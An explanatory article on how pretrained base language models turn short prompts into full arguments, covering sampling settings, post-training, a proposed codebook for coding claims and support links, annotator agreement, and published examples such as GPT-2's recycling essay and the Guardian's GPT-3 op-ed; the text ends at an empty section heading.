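# How pretrained base language models extend short prompts into full arguments

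## Base models, short prompts and the question being asked

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not trained to act as an assistant. Its only task in pretraining is to predict what comes next in a document, given the beginning. When given a sentence or two (the prompt), it produces a continuation (the completion). Some completions ramble or restate the prompt, while others develop into a whole argument, with reasons and a reply to an objection, even though the prompt contains no instruction to argue.

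*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, called the model "chameleon-like" because its output took on the style and content of the prompt. The hand-picked samples included an argument against recycling. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and on subjects common in the training data, about half the samples were reasonable. Base models have improved enormously since then, but a striking sample still proves little unless readers know how it was generated and chosen.

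### How a base model writes

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training documents, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe them, include books, news articles, computer code and conversations from web forums. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the quantity that training minimises:

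$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the training data, $x_t$ for token number $t$ of a document and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

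The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or good reasoning, so these lower the loss only where they help to predict the text, which they often do. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. Similarly, predicting the second half of an opinion column well should require some understanding of how columnists argue.

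Writing is this prediction run in a loop. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the draw lands on a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $n$ tokens, counting the end token, the probability of the whole completion is a product:

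$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the preceding text, including the tokens the loop has just added. If the opening sentence happens to condemn zoos, every later probability depends on that condemnation, and a long one-sided essay may result from one early draw. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes the process as a tree in which each node is the text so far, each branch is a possible next token and each leaf is a finished completion. Two paths with the same latest token can still continue very differently because their earlier text differs.

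The product also makes any particular completion fantastically improbable. Three hundred tokens at a probability of 0.5 each give $0.5^{300}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. It is therefore no use asking how likely a model is to write one given essay. The quantity worth having is the total probability of all the completions that reach a conclusion $c$:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ reaches } c} P(y \mid x)$$

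Nobody can add up that many terms, so a tester samples completions and counts how many reach each conclusion and how many reach none. These counts, as shares of the sample, form the prompt's conclusion distribution.

### Temperature and top-p sampling

Software usually reshapes the probabilities before it draws a token. The temperature, $\tau$, sharpens or flattens them. If $u_i$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $i$, the probability becomes

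$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, their probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With $p$ = 0.9 and the same four tokens at temperature 1, the last one drops out and the others rise to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling. Working with GPT-2, the researchers found that searching for highly probable text led to loops, since each repetition of a phrase made another more likely. Sampling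 from the full list also failed, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together held enough probability to derail the text.

GPT-2 is very small by present standards, and those failures may be less severe in larger models. Decoding settings still matter to anyone who reads a completion as evidence. Suppose a model's next token determines whether a text will support or oppose a proposal, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 0 every sample will support it, so an almost even split will look unanimous. Two recent studies of open-ended text, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) and *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), use temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.9, which stays fairly close to the model's own probabilities.

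### Post-training and the chat template

Few people use a base model directly. Developers put it through post-training, further training that makes it follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Lambert divides post-training into training on examples of instructions and good responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B also names Bush, but stops after two sentences. The base model adds much more than the prompt requires, and none of the added text is an argument.

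A chat template formats a conversation as a single text for a post-trained model. It wraps each message in special tokens that label it as coming from the system (the operator's background instructions), the user or the assistant, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model needs only the text it will continue, and chat formatting can ruin its output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

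Base models are, however, trained on many ordinary written dialogues. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as in a quiz. If the same question appears in a script with a user and an assistant, the most likely next line is an answer. The prompt alone can therefore make a base model respond like an assistant.

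Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the effect of the chat template on a post-trained model's behaviour from the effect of the training itself. The study compared eight pairs of base and post-trained models, the largest with nine billion parameters. The prompts invited the models to describe themselves, and an automatic judge looked for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Post-trained models produced them in 53% of responses with the chat template and 36% without it, while base models produced them in 12%. A post-trained model without its template therefore still behaves differently from a base model, though base models also produce some assistant phrases.

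Base and post-trained models differ in the same way when the task is to continue a text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) used both kinds to build collections of machine-written English and Czech. The base models needed only the beginning of each source text. The post-trained models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it unless instructed to continue it.

### What "unprompted" means

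Every completion has a prompt, so "unprompted" here means only that nothing in the prompt indicates that an argument should follow. An instruction to write an essay indicates this, and so does a headline such as "Five reasons to close the zoo", even though it contains no instruction.

Kwon and Zou also removed the subject from the prompt. They gave sixteen models 36 openings such as "Actually," with no chat template, and collected 256,000 samples. The texts still had subjects. More than half of what the GPT-OSS models wrote was programming or mathematics, while literature was the most common subject for the Llama models. With a chat template, the models often just asked what the user wanted. All sixteen models were post-trained, so the figures do not describe base models, but they show how training can supply a subject when the prompt does not.

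The prompts that matter for the present question do name a subject. They differ in how much they settle about the conclusion. Take a city zoo:

- A fixed prompt states the conclusion: "The city should close its zoo. No enclosure can give an elephant a decent life."
- A leaning prompt favours a conclusion without stating it: "For thirty-one years the elephant at the city zoo has paced the same strip of concrete."
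- An open prompt raises the question and favours no answer: "On Thursday the council will vote on whether to keep the city zoo or close it."

Suppose all three prompts lead to an essay in favour of closing the zoo. The fixed prompt already contained that conclusion, though the model may deserve credit for the reasons. With the open prompt, the model supplied the conclusion as well. The leaning prompt is harder to classify, because a reader can predict the conclusion from it but can't point to the words that state it.

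An open prompt still steers the completion in other ways. The sentence about the council sounds like local news, which mostly reports disputes without taking a side. If a model never argues after that prompt, the reason may be the genre rather than the model's ability to write an argument.

### Three questions that people run together

"The model went beyond the prompt" can mean at least three things. The first is that the completion adds claims that neither repeat the prompt nor follow from it, here called the extension. The second is that the extension is a full argument, with a conclusion, at least two connected reasons, and either an answer to an objection or a worked-out consequence. (A systematic position is a full argument that also states a general principle and applies it to more than one question.) The third is that the model has a stable leaning, meaning that the same stance recurs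 across many samples, wordings and related questions.

These come apart easily. Here are two invented completions of the open prompt about the council vote:

> The vote follows two years of falling attendance. The zoo keeps 340 animals and employs 61 people. Doors open at six.

> It should close. Elephants need more room than any site in the city can offer, and the money that heats their barn in winter would protect far more of them in the wild. Watching an elephant pace doesn't teach children to love animals, though some parents say visits here do.

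The report on attendance adds plenty of content but no argument. The plea to close the zoo adds content and a full argument, but it isn't a systematic position because it doesn't apply a general principle to any other question.

Neither text reveals a stable leaning. Suppose the tester samples 100 completions and gets 58 news reports, 22 arguments for keeping the zoo and 20 for closing it. The model can evidently produce full arguments on the subject, but it shows no consistent preference between the two sides. Another model could have a stable leaning without producing any full arguments. For example, 90 of its 100 completions might end with only the remark that the zoo should stay, with much the same result when the prompt is reworded or is about an aquarium.

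*Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how post-training changes the views that models express, makes a related distinction between a stance, which is the explicit position in a response, and a value, which is the hidden disposition behind such positions. It treats a stance as a sign of the underlying value. Inferring a value from a base model's stances requires many samples, because the next response to the same prompt may take the opposite position. Even a stance that recurs across samples may reflect the kind of author whose text the prompt resembles, rather than a value of the model itself.

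### Why base-model text counts as evidence

Researchers study base models to learn what pretraining alone puts into a model. If a trait is present before post-training begins, it cannot have originated in post-training. Fortier and colleagues make this argument about the sameness of chatbot answers, based partly on how base models completed a metaphor. They also found that putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front of an otherwise identical prompt made the metaphors more alike. Had they tried only the plain prompt, they could have concluded that the base models had no strong preferences.

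Other work of this kind examines a model's probabilities or internal activity. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concerns the models that score answers during post-training. Those built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, and the study traces the difference to the probabilities that the underlying base models assign. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how Gemma 2 27B represents different characters internally and found nearly the same map in its base version, which suggests that the map came from pretraining. But for this comparison they gave the base model text from the post-trained one. Their result therefore concerns what a base model can represent and does not show what it would write if it continued a prompt itself.

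Completions of short prompts could fill that gap. If a model that has not been trained to be helpful produces a full argument without being asked for one, that would be direct evidence of what prediction alone can yield. Some models would give cleaner evidence than others. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on the output of other language models, and it treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. Fortier and colleagues had a similar suspicion about Qwen3, whose base model converged on its most frequent metaphors with less help from the prompt than the others needed. A tidy, balanced essay from a recent base model may therefore partly reflect assistant-written text that people have posted on the web.

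## Deciding what counts as a full argument

Two readers of the invented plea to close the zoo might count its reasons differently. One finds three: the elephants' need for room, better uses for the money, and the poor lesson a zoo teaches children. The other finds two, because they read the remark about children as a reply to the parents who value their visits. Over hundreds of completions, such disagreements could hide real differences between models or prompts. Readers therefore need a shared set of rules, which researchers call a codebook. In the codebook proposed here, a reader (the coder) splits a completion into claims, compares each claim with the prompt, and then works out which claims support which.

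### Splitting the completion into claims

A claim is a statement that a reader could accept or reject on its own. "The zoo is old and loses money" contains two claims, since an old zoo might be profitable. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting sentences into claims, requires that each claim contain at most one checkable assertion, that the claims together cover the sentence, that everything the sentence names appear in at least one claim, and that no two claims be near-paraphrases.

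The coder also counts claims that nobody can check, such as "a city should not keep elephants". The rule against counting near-paraphrases should apply to the whole completion, so a point made three times counts once. A rhetorical question counts if it plainly asserts something.

Each claim also has to make sense alone. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) distinguishes decomposition, which divides a sentence, from decontextualisation, which adds what a reader needs to understand each part. For example, decontextualisation turns "It should close" into "The city zoo should close". According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the claim must also mean the same in isolation as it did in context. A coder who adds more than this requires ends up coding text they wrote themselves. *TriQua* (2026) checks whether each extracted fact keeps the meaning of the source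 and adds nothing unsupported.

Finally, the coder notes whose claim it is. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) separates a paper's own claims from those it attributes to earlier research. The same distinction matters in a completion. "Some parents say visits help" reports an opposing view, and a coder who overlooks "some parents say" could count an objection as one of the writer's reasons.

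### Comparing each claim with the prompt

Language researchers say that one text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof and suits ordinary prose better. Researchers usually sort pairs of texts under three labels. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a dataset in which people read a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label: one that is definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that may be true (neutral) and one that is definitely false (contradiction).

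For a completion, the prompt takes the place of the caption. Entailment runs in one direction, so it can separate a repeat from a consequence. Take the open prompt "On Thursday the council will vote on whether to keep the city zoo or close it":

- A claim repeats the prompt if it and some part of the prompt entail each other: "The council votes on the zoo's closure on Thursday."
- A claim follows from the prompt if the prompt entails it but the reverse does not hold: "The city has a zoo."
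- Any other claim is new: "Elephants need more room than the city can offer."

A claim that contradicts the prompt ("the council voted last week") also counts as new, but it should get a separate mark because the completion may have drifted from the prompt. Claims are compared only with the prompt, not with earlier parts of the completion, so if a model writes that the elephants have two acres and then that they lack space, both claims are new. They may still be copied from the training text, which requires a separate check.

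Background knowledge makes some cases hard. In the leaning prompt, an elephant has paced the same strip of concrete for thirty-one years. It follows that the elephant is over thirty. It probably also follows that the elephant is unhappy under the "most likely true" standard, but not under the "definitely true" standard. The coders have to choose one standard, and "most likely true" is more cautious because it credits the model with less.

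### Finding what supports what

Argument mining is the extraction of argument structure from text. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) presents a widely used scheme and applies it to 402 student essays. Each essay has a major claim, which is the writer's standpoint. Claims support or attack the major claim, and premises support or attack a claim or another premise, forming a tree with the major claim at its root. In the paper's sample essay, the premise that cloned organs match a patient's tissue supports the claim that cloning will help people who need transplants, which in turn supports the writer's favourable view of cloning.

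The system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) builds such structures from the top down. It prompts a language model to find the main conclusion, then the claims that support or attack it, and then repeats the search for each of those claims until none remain. Human coders can work in the same order. For a yes-or-no question such as the zoo's closure, they can record the conclusion as favour, against or none, the labels that *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes for classifying opinions. If the completion only hints at a conclusion, the coder records none, because two coders may infer different conclusions from the same hint.

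Some premises support a conclusion only as a pair, and the pair counts as one reason. For example, the fact that a zoo's elephants have two acres supports closing the zoo only if the reader also knows how far elephants walk.

Support can also take several forms. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, distinguish inference, analogy, contradiction and the division of a problem into cases. They used a panel of language models to classify more than a thousand arguments and found all four forms in mathematical proofs, but almost only inference in legal and everyday arguments. Coders of opinion pieces will therefore mostly find inference, but an analogy, such as a comparison with a circus that closed, can also count as support.

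Argumentation theorists often ask whether a reason is acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A support link requires only relevance, meaning that the claim, if true, would give a reader some reason to accept the conclusion. Its truth and sufficiency affect how good the argument is, which is a separate judgment. Researchers also separate identifying an argument's structure from judging its quality. *ArgInstruct* (Stahl, Park and colleagues, 2025) divides work on computational argumentation into mining, assessment and generation, and describes quality assessment as subjective. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) scores essays for relevance, content, structure, style and overall quality. A coder could add such scores later, but they don't affect whether a text is a full argument.

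Three further marks depend on the links:

- **Objection met.** The text states an objection and attacks it. It can deny the objection or, as Pirozelli and colleagues explain, accept it and attack the inference. Someone who argues from a wet lawn to rain can hear that the lawn is dry, or that the sprinkler ran overnight. Mentioning the other side is not enough.
- **Consequence drawn out.** The text says what would follow from accepting the conclusion and develops the point: closing the zoo means finding homes for 340 animals, so the last visitors may come two years from now.
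- **Principle carried over.** The text states a general rule and uses it to reach a verdict on a second question.

### Two measures and a scale

With the claims marked, two simple fractions describe a completion:

$$\text{extension share} = \frac{\text{new claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{support share} = \frac{\text{new claims tied to the conclusion}}{\text{new claims}}$$

Both are proposed here for illustration. They are not established metrics.

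A claim is tied to the conclusion if a chain of support or attack links leads from it to the conclusion, so an objection and the reply to it both count. The conclusion is not tied to itself, so a verdict with no reasons has a support share of 0. For the same reason, an argument from an open prompt falls a little short of 1 even if every other claim is tied to the conclusion. With a fixed prompt, the conclusion is a repeat and isn't counted, so the share can reach 1. This difference matters when comparing support shares across different kinds of prompt.

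The links and marks also place the completion on a scale. The systematic position stands at the top, with the full argument one step below it. Completions that fall short of a full argument are of two kinds:

- **Drift:** most of the new claims neither bear on a conclusion nor say anything about the prompt's subject.
- **Elaboration:** most of them do one or the other, but the text lacks something that a full argument needs. The invented news report about attendance at the zoo belongs here.

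A completion that only repeats the prompt has no extension, so it has no place on the scale.

### A worked example

Here is an invented completion of the open prompt about the council vote:

> The council votes Thursday on whether to close the zoo. The zoo should close. Rebuilding the elephant house would cost more than the zoo earns in ten years. Even then the elephants would have only two acres, and a wild herd walks for miles every day. People say children need to see real animals. They can see them at the wetland reserve, twenty minutes away by bus. A city should not keep an animal whose needs it cannot meet. By the same rule, the pony rides in Mill Park should end, because the ponies stand on hot asphalt all summer. My grandfather helped build the zoo's front gate.

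| No. | Claim | Compared with the prompt | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council votes on Thursday on closing the zoo | Repeats | None |
| 2 | The zoo's future is not settled yet | Follows | None |
| 3 | The zoo should close | New | Conclusion |
| 4 | A new elephant house would cost more than ten years' earnings | New | Supports 3 |
| 5 | The elephants would still have only two acres | New | Supports 3, with 6 |
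| 6 | A wild herd walks for miles every day | New | Supports 3, with 5 |
| 7 | Children need to see real animals (reported view) | New | Attacks 3 |
| 8 | Children can see real animals at the wetland reserve | New | Attacks the objection in 7 |
| 9 | The reserve is twenty minutes away by bus | New | Supports 8 |
| 10 | A city should not keep an animal whose needs it cannot meet | New | Supports 3 and 11 |
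| 11 | The pony rides should end | New | Second verdict |
| 12 | The ponies stand on hot asphalt all summer | New | Supports 11 |
| 13 | The writer's grandfather helped to build the gate | New | None |

Eleven of the thirteen claims are new, so the extension share is 0.85. Seven of those eleven (claims 4 to 10) are connected to the conclusion, so the support share is 0.64. The text is a systematic position because it gives separate reasons about money and space, answers an objection, and applies its rule about animals' needs to the ponies as well as the zoo.

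Removing the two sentences about the rule and the ponies would reduce the text to a full argument but raise its support share to 6/8, or 0.75. The ponies have no bearing on whether the zoo should close, so they lower the share even though they raise the text to the top of the scale. The shares describe a completion but can't replace the marks. Removing the sentences about children as well would leave a conclusion and two reasons but no reply to an objection, so the text would count as elaboration.

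Another coder might count the two acres and the wild herd as one claim, and the reserve and its distance as another. That would leave eleven claims, nine of them new, with five of those nine tied to the conclusion, for shares of 0.82 and 0.56. The completion would stay at the same point on the scale, but a difference of 0.08 in support share between two models would mean little if different people had coded their completions.

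The next completion of the same prompt, also invented, is fluent but disconnected:

> Zoos come in many sizes, and the oldest one still open is in Vienna. Cities are also changing quickly. Many people now work from home, and bus timetables have not kept up. Therefore, trust between a council and its residents matters more than ever. Elephants, for their part, are pregnant for nearly two years. Visitors of all ages enjoy the zoo. In conclusion, the zoo should stay open.

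This completion makes nine claims, all new, so the extension share is 1. Only the claim about visitors' enjoyment supports the conclusion, so the support share is 1/9, or 0.11. Apart from that claim and the conclusion, nothing in the text concerns the future of this city's zoo. The text counts as drift, although it goes further beyond the prompt than the first completion did.

### How well people and models agree

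Raw agreement flatters coders when one label is very common. In Stab and Gurevych's essays most pairs of claims had no link, so the coders agreed about support on 92.3% of pairs. Yet when one coder marked a support link, another coder did so only about 60% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures that correct for chance, such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

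where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa has the same two reference points, and for the support links it was 0.71.

People agree fairly well on which sentences make claims, but less well on what those claims say. Verma and colleagues had specialists code sentences from research papers. The alpha for whether a sentence made a claim was 0.80, and the coders found the same number of claims in 93% of the sentences they coded in common. The alpha for the relation a claim asserted between two things was 0.46.

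Coders find it harder to agree on the links between units of an argument. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), which covers 226 Chinese essays, reports a kappa of 0.95 for where each unit began and ended but 0.68 for the relations between units. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three experts on EU politics decided whether one argument supported another, attacked it or did neither, and their kappas were only 0.30 to 0.54. In the school essay corpus, alpha was 0.58 for relations but 0.95 for overall quality. Coders can apparently agree that an essay is good without agreeing on how its reasons fit together, so an overall quality rating is a poor substitute for tracing the links.

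People also sometimes disagree about entailment. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that people often label the same pair of texts differently, and that models tend to do better on pairs where people agree. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) endorses an earlier finding that most of the models' supposed mistakes are on questions where people may also disagree.

How well a model can do the coding depends on the step. In Verma and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three models agreed with the human majority on which sentences made claims (kappa 0.82), though the models tended to find more claims per sentence than people did. Pirozelli and colleagues' system identified 92.5% of the conclusions and 80.6% of the links in short textbook arguments. On student essays it found almost none of the links, largely because the test required it to mark exactly the same stretches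 of text as the human coders. Even when it was given the correct stretches, its F1 score for links, which reflects both missed and false links, was only 23 out of 100. The structures it produced also varied considerably between runs.

In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested models on sentences about eight disputed topics, which human coders had labelled as for, against or no argument. GPT-5.2 classified 78.0% of the sentences correctly. The models' most common error was to read a neutral sentence as an argument, which would inflate the support share in the present scheme. Some of these errors may come from faulty labels. In a sample of 442 sentences on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the labels, a new human coder judged 46% to be borderline, but considered the model wrong on 80% of the full sample.

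Better instructions can help both people and models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases for one difficult task, and agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

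The models in that study also disagreed mainly on texts that divided the students. Testers can therefore run several models and send the texts on which they differ to human coders. Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than their number suggests. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the votes of 32 models with the split among 100 people who had labelled the same inference problems. All 32 models together matched that split about as well as two to four human labels would, because the models tended to err in the same direction.

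Some claims will remain doubtful under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues recommend computing a result twice, counting every doubtful case first one way and then the other. In the worked example, the remark about the grandfather could be a concession, meant to show that the writer has no grudge against the zoo. If the coders can't decide, the support share is either 7/11 (0.64) or 8/11 (0.73), depending on how the remark is counted.

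All these figures come from human-written texts. Agreement on base-model completions could well be lower, because a completion may change subject halfway or stop mid-sentence.

### What misleads coders

Length can easily make a completion seem deeper than it is. The rule against near-paraphrases corrects for repetition by counting ten paragraphs that restate one reason as one reason. It doesn't remove factual padding, but facts that have no bearing on the conclusion lower the support share. A length limit can distort the coding in the other direction, because the software may stop the model before it writes its reply to an objection. Testers should therefore report the number of claims and whether the completion ended on its own.

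Connectives can also mislead the coder. Stab and Gurevych observe that "therefore" can signal a claim and "because" a premise, and these cues are useful in student essays. But a base model learns where such words usually occur, and may put one between unrelated sentences. The coder can delete the connective and ask whether the first sentence still gives a reason for the second. In the disconnected completion, outdated bus timetables give no reason to think that trust in the council matters more than ever. Real support may also have no connective, as with the cost of the elephant house. Models make mistakes with these words too. Pietroń and colleagues counted about 1,291 misclassified sentences that contained words such as "because" or "therefore", and noted that GPT-5.2 sometimes gave them too much weight.

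Readers can also mistake a familiar essay layout for reasoning. Persuasive essays usually state their standpoint, the major claim, in the introduction and again at the end, with the arguments in between. Stab and Gurevych note that major claims are easy to locate because of where they usually occur, and their coders agreed more on these (a kappa of 0.88) than on other claims (0.64). A model that has learned the layout can put a verdict after "In conclusion" even when the preceding text doesn't support it.

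One way to check whether a text is a full argument is to reverse its verdict and reread it. If the disconnected completion ended "the zoo should close", only the sentence about visitors would look out of place. In the worked example, changing "It should close" to "It should stay open" would turn the cost of the elephant house and the two acres into objections, and the reply about the wetland reserve would support the wrong side.

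## What published completions have shown so far

Developers and journalists have published some striking essays by base models. They usually include the prompts, but rarely the other completions the models produced.

### Prompts that state the conclusion

GPT-2's argument against recycling, one of the samples OpenAI published in 2019, is a clear example of a base model turning a couple of lines into an essay. Boing Boing's *This AI is so good at writing* (2019) reprinted it with its prompt, "Recycling is good for the world", followed by "NO! YOU COULD NOT BE MORE WRONG!!" The second line rejects the first, so the prompt set the essay's position before the model wrote anything, and the capital letters set its tone.

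GPT-2 was a true base model. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had voted up. Those pages presumably contain a good deal of angry opinion.

The completion repeats the verdict and adds that recycling is bad for the environment, for health and for the economy. It addresses each in turn, claiming that recycling contributes to global warming, causes obesity, heart disease and cancer, and raises prices. The text then changes direction and calls for a return to basics "in our recycling efforts". It lists the materials that go into paper, says that every step of making paper creates waste, and ends with advice on how to keep recycling running efficiently.

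Under the coding rules proposed above, the essay makes about twenty claims. All but one are new, and that one repeats the prompt, so the extension share is about 0.95. Roughly twelve of the new claims support the verdict, so the support share is a little over 0.6. The invented essay about the zoo and the ponies had almost the same support share and was a systematic position, but the recycling essay counts only as elaboration, not as a full argument. It gives plenty of reasons, including an absurd one about obesity that would count against recycling if it were true, but it answers no objection. A lenient coder might accept the return to basics as a consequence drawn out, but someone who thinks recycling is a "colossal waste" has no reason to want it to run efficiently.

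The essay's argument breaks halfway through. If its verdict were reversed, the first half would no longer make sense, but the second half would read just as well, because the waste involved in making new paper is, if anything, a reason to recycle old paper. OpenAI listed unnatural changes of topic among GPT-2's known weaknesses.

OpenAI labelled this completion "25 tries", which presumably means someone chose it from 25. The best of 25 can be good even when most are poor, and the other 24 don't appear beside it. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples on familiar subjects, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, were reasonable. But a text can be reasonable without arguing for anything, so the estimate doesn't show how often the model argued well. In a footnote, OpenAI judged its hand-picked samples "not too unrepresentative" of what the model usually produced.

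OpenAI later published about 250,000 GPT-2 outputs for each combination of model and sampling setting, which someone could use to count how often the model argued at all. *OpenGPT-2*, a later account of an independent attempt to rebuild the model, includes a sample from the same recycling prompt. The rebuilt model's text begins "That's because recycling is all", so it also gave a reason immediately. But the replication reused a prompt that OpenAI had already found to work, so the sample is little evidence of how GPT-2 would have handled prompts that nobody had picked for display.

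In September 2020, the *Guardian* ran an opinion piece generated by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3 had not been trained as an assistant at the time, so the newspaper's instructions were just text for it to continue. Most of the prompt is available in Tobitt's *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (2020) and The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020). The newspaper asked for an opinion piece of about 500 words, in simple language, on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". It also supplied an introduction whose AI narrator mentions Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and promises that "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans".

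This prompt gives the essay's conclusion, its narrator, and an objection to answer, which is Hawking's warning. The model had to supply only the reasons for the conclusion and the reply to Hawking.

Readers can't tell how well the model did this because the published essay is a composite. Liam Porr, a computer science student who ran the model for the newspaper, generated eight essays, and the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found "most thought-provoking". For anyone interested in argument, this is a worse problem than the prompt, because if a reason comes from one essay and the reply to an objection from another, the editor made the connection between them. When The Next Web reported on the essay, the *Guardian* had neither published the eight originals nor listed its changes, and The Next Web suspected that the editors had thrown out a lot of incomprehensible text. Daniel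 Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said that the originals would have been more interesting to see.

Fontanella-Khan defended the splicing by saying that newspapers treat human writers the same way and that the piece represented the best GPT-3 could do. The newspaper said it could have run any one of the essays whole. She also told Tobitt that the eight essays differed greatly in style and argument. Some passages were cheeky and others earnest, and one essay brought up political polarisation. If so, a prompt that fixes the conclusion can still let the reasons vary between samples, and the splicing hid variation that would have been worth documenting.

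The essay was fluent and was shared more than 46,000 times. RMIT, an Australian university, wrote that people could by then tell GPT-3's articles from human ones only about half the time. Readers can share an essay, or take it for a person's work, without checking whether its reasons support its conclusion, and The Next Web noticed a few logical fallacies in this one.

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that GPT-3 could produce ideologically consistent extremist text from short prompts.

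### A model trained on one philosopher

Extra training can make a model favour a conclusion, just as a prompt can. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for writing about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each. They excluded some answers because of their length but didn't select the best ones, so the answers are much more representative of the model's output than the recycling essay or the *Guardian* piece.

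Participants tried to pick Dennett's own answer out of the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while people without that background did little better than chance at telling the machine's answers from a human philosopher's.

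Experts chose Dennett's own answer 51% of the time. The other 49% of their choices were spread over four machine answers, an average of about 12% each. The result was therefore not a draw between Dennett and the machine, since his answer received about four times as many votes as the average machine answer.

The model in this study was GPT-3 with extra training on the work of one man with well-known views. This training used the same kind of prediction as the original training and didn't teach the model to act as an assistant, but the result was no longer a plain base model. A base model has learned from millions of writers. Asked whether people have free will, it might continue as a student, a priest or a physicist would, and it might say yes in one sample and no in the next. The extra training made text in this man's manner, with his opinions, far more probable. Although the questions were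 open in form, the training had much the same effect as a prompt that favors one side, so we can't tell from the answers which side GPT-3 would have taken without it.

The answers also can't show much about long arguments. They ran from 37 to 146 words, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that they lack a lengthy argumentative structure. An answer of 146 words can still be a full argument by the definition used here (the invented zoo essay is shorter), but the experts judged whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether its reasons connected.

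The study may be most useful to testers for checking their own methods. A model trained on one philosopher should have a leaning that is already roughly known. A procedure that fails to detect it probably won't find a subtler one in a base model.

### Prompts that leave more to the model

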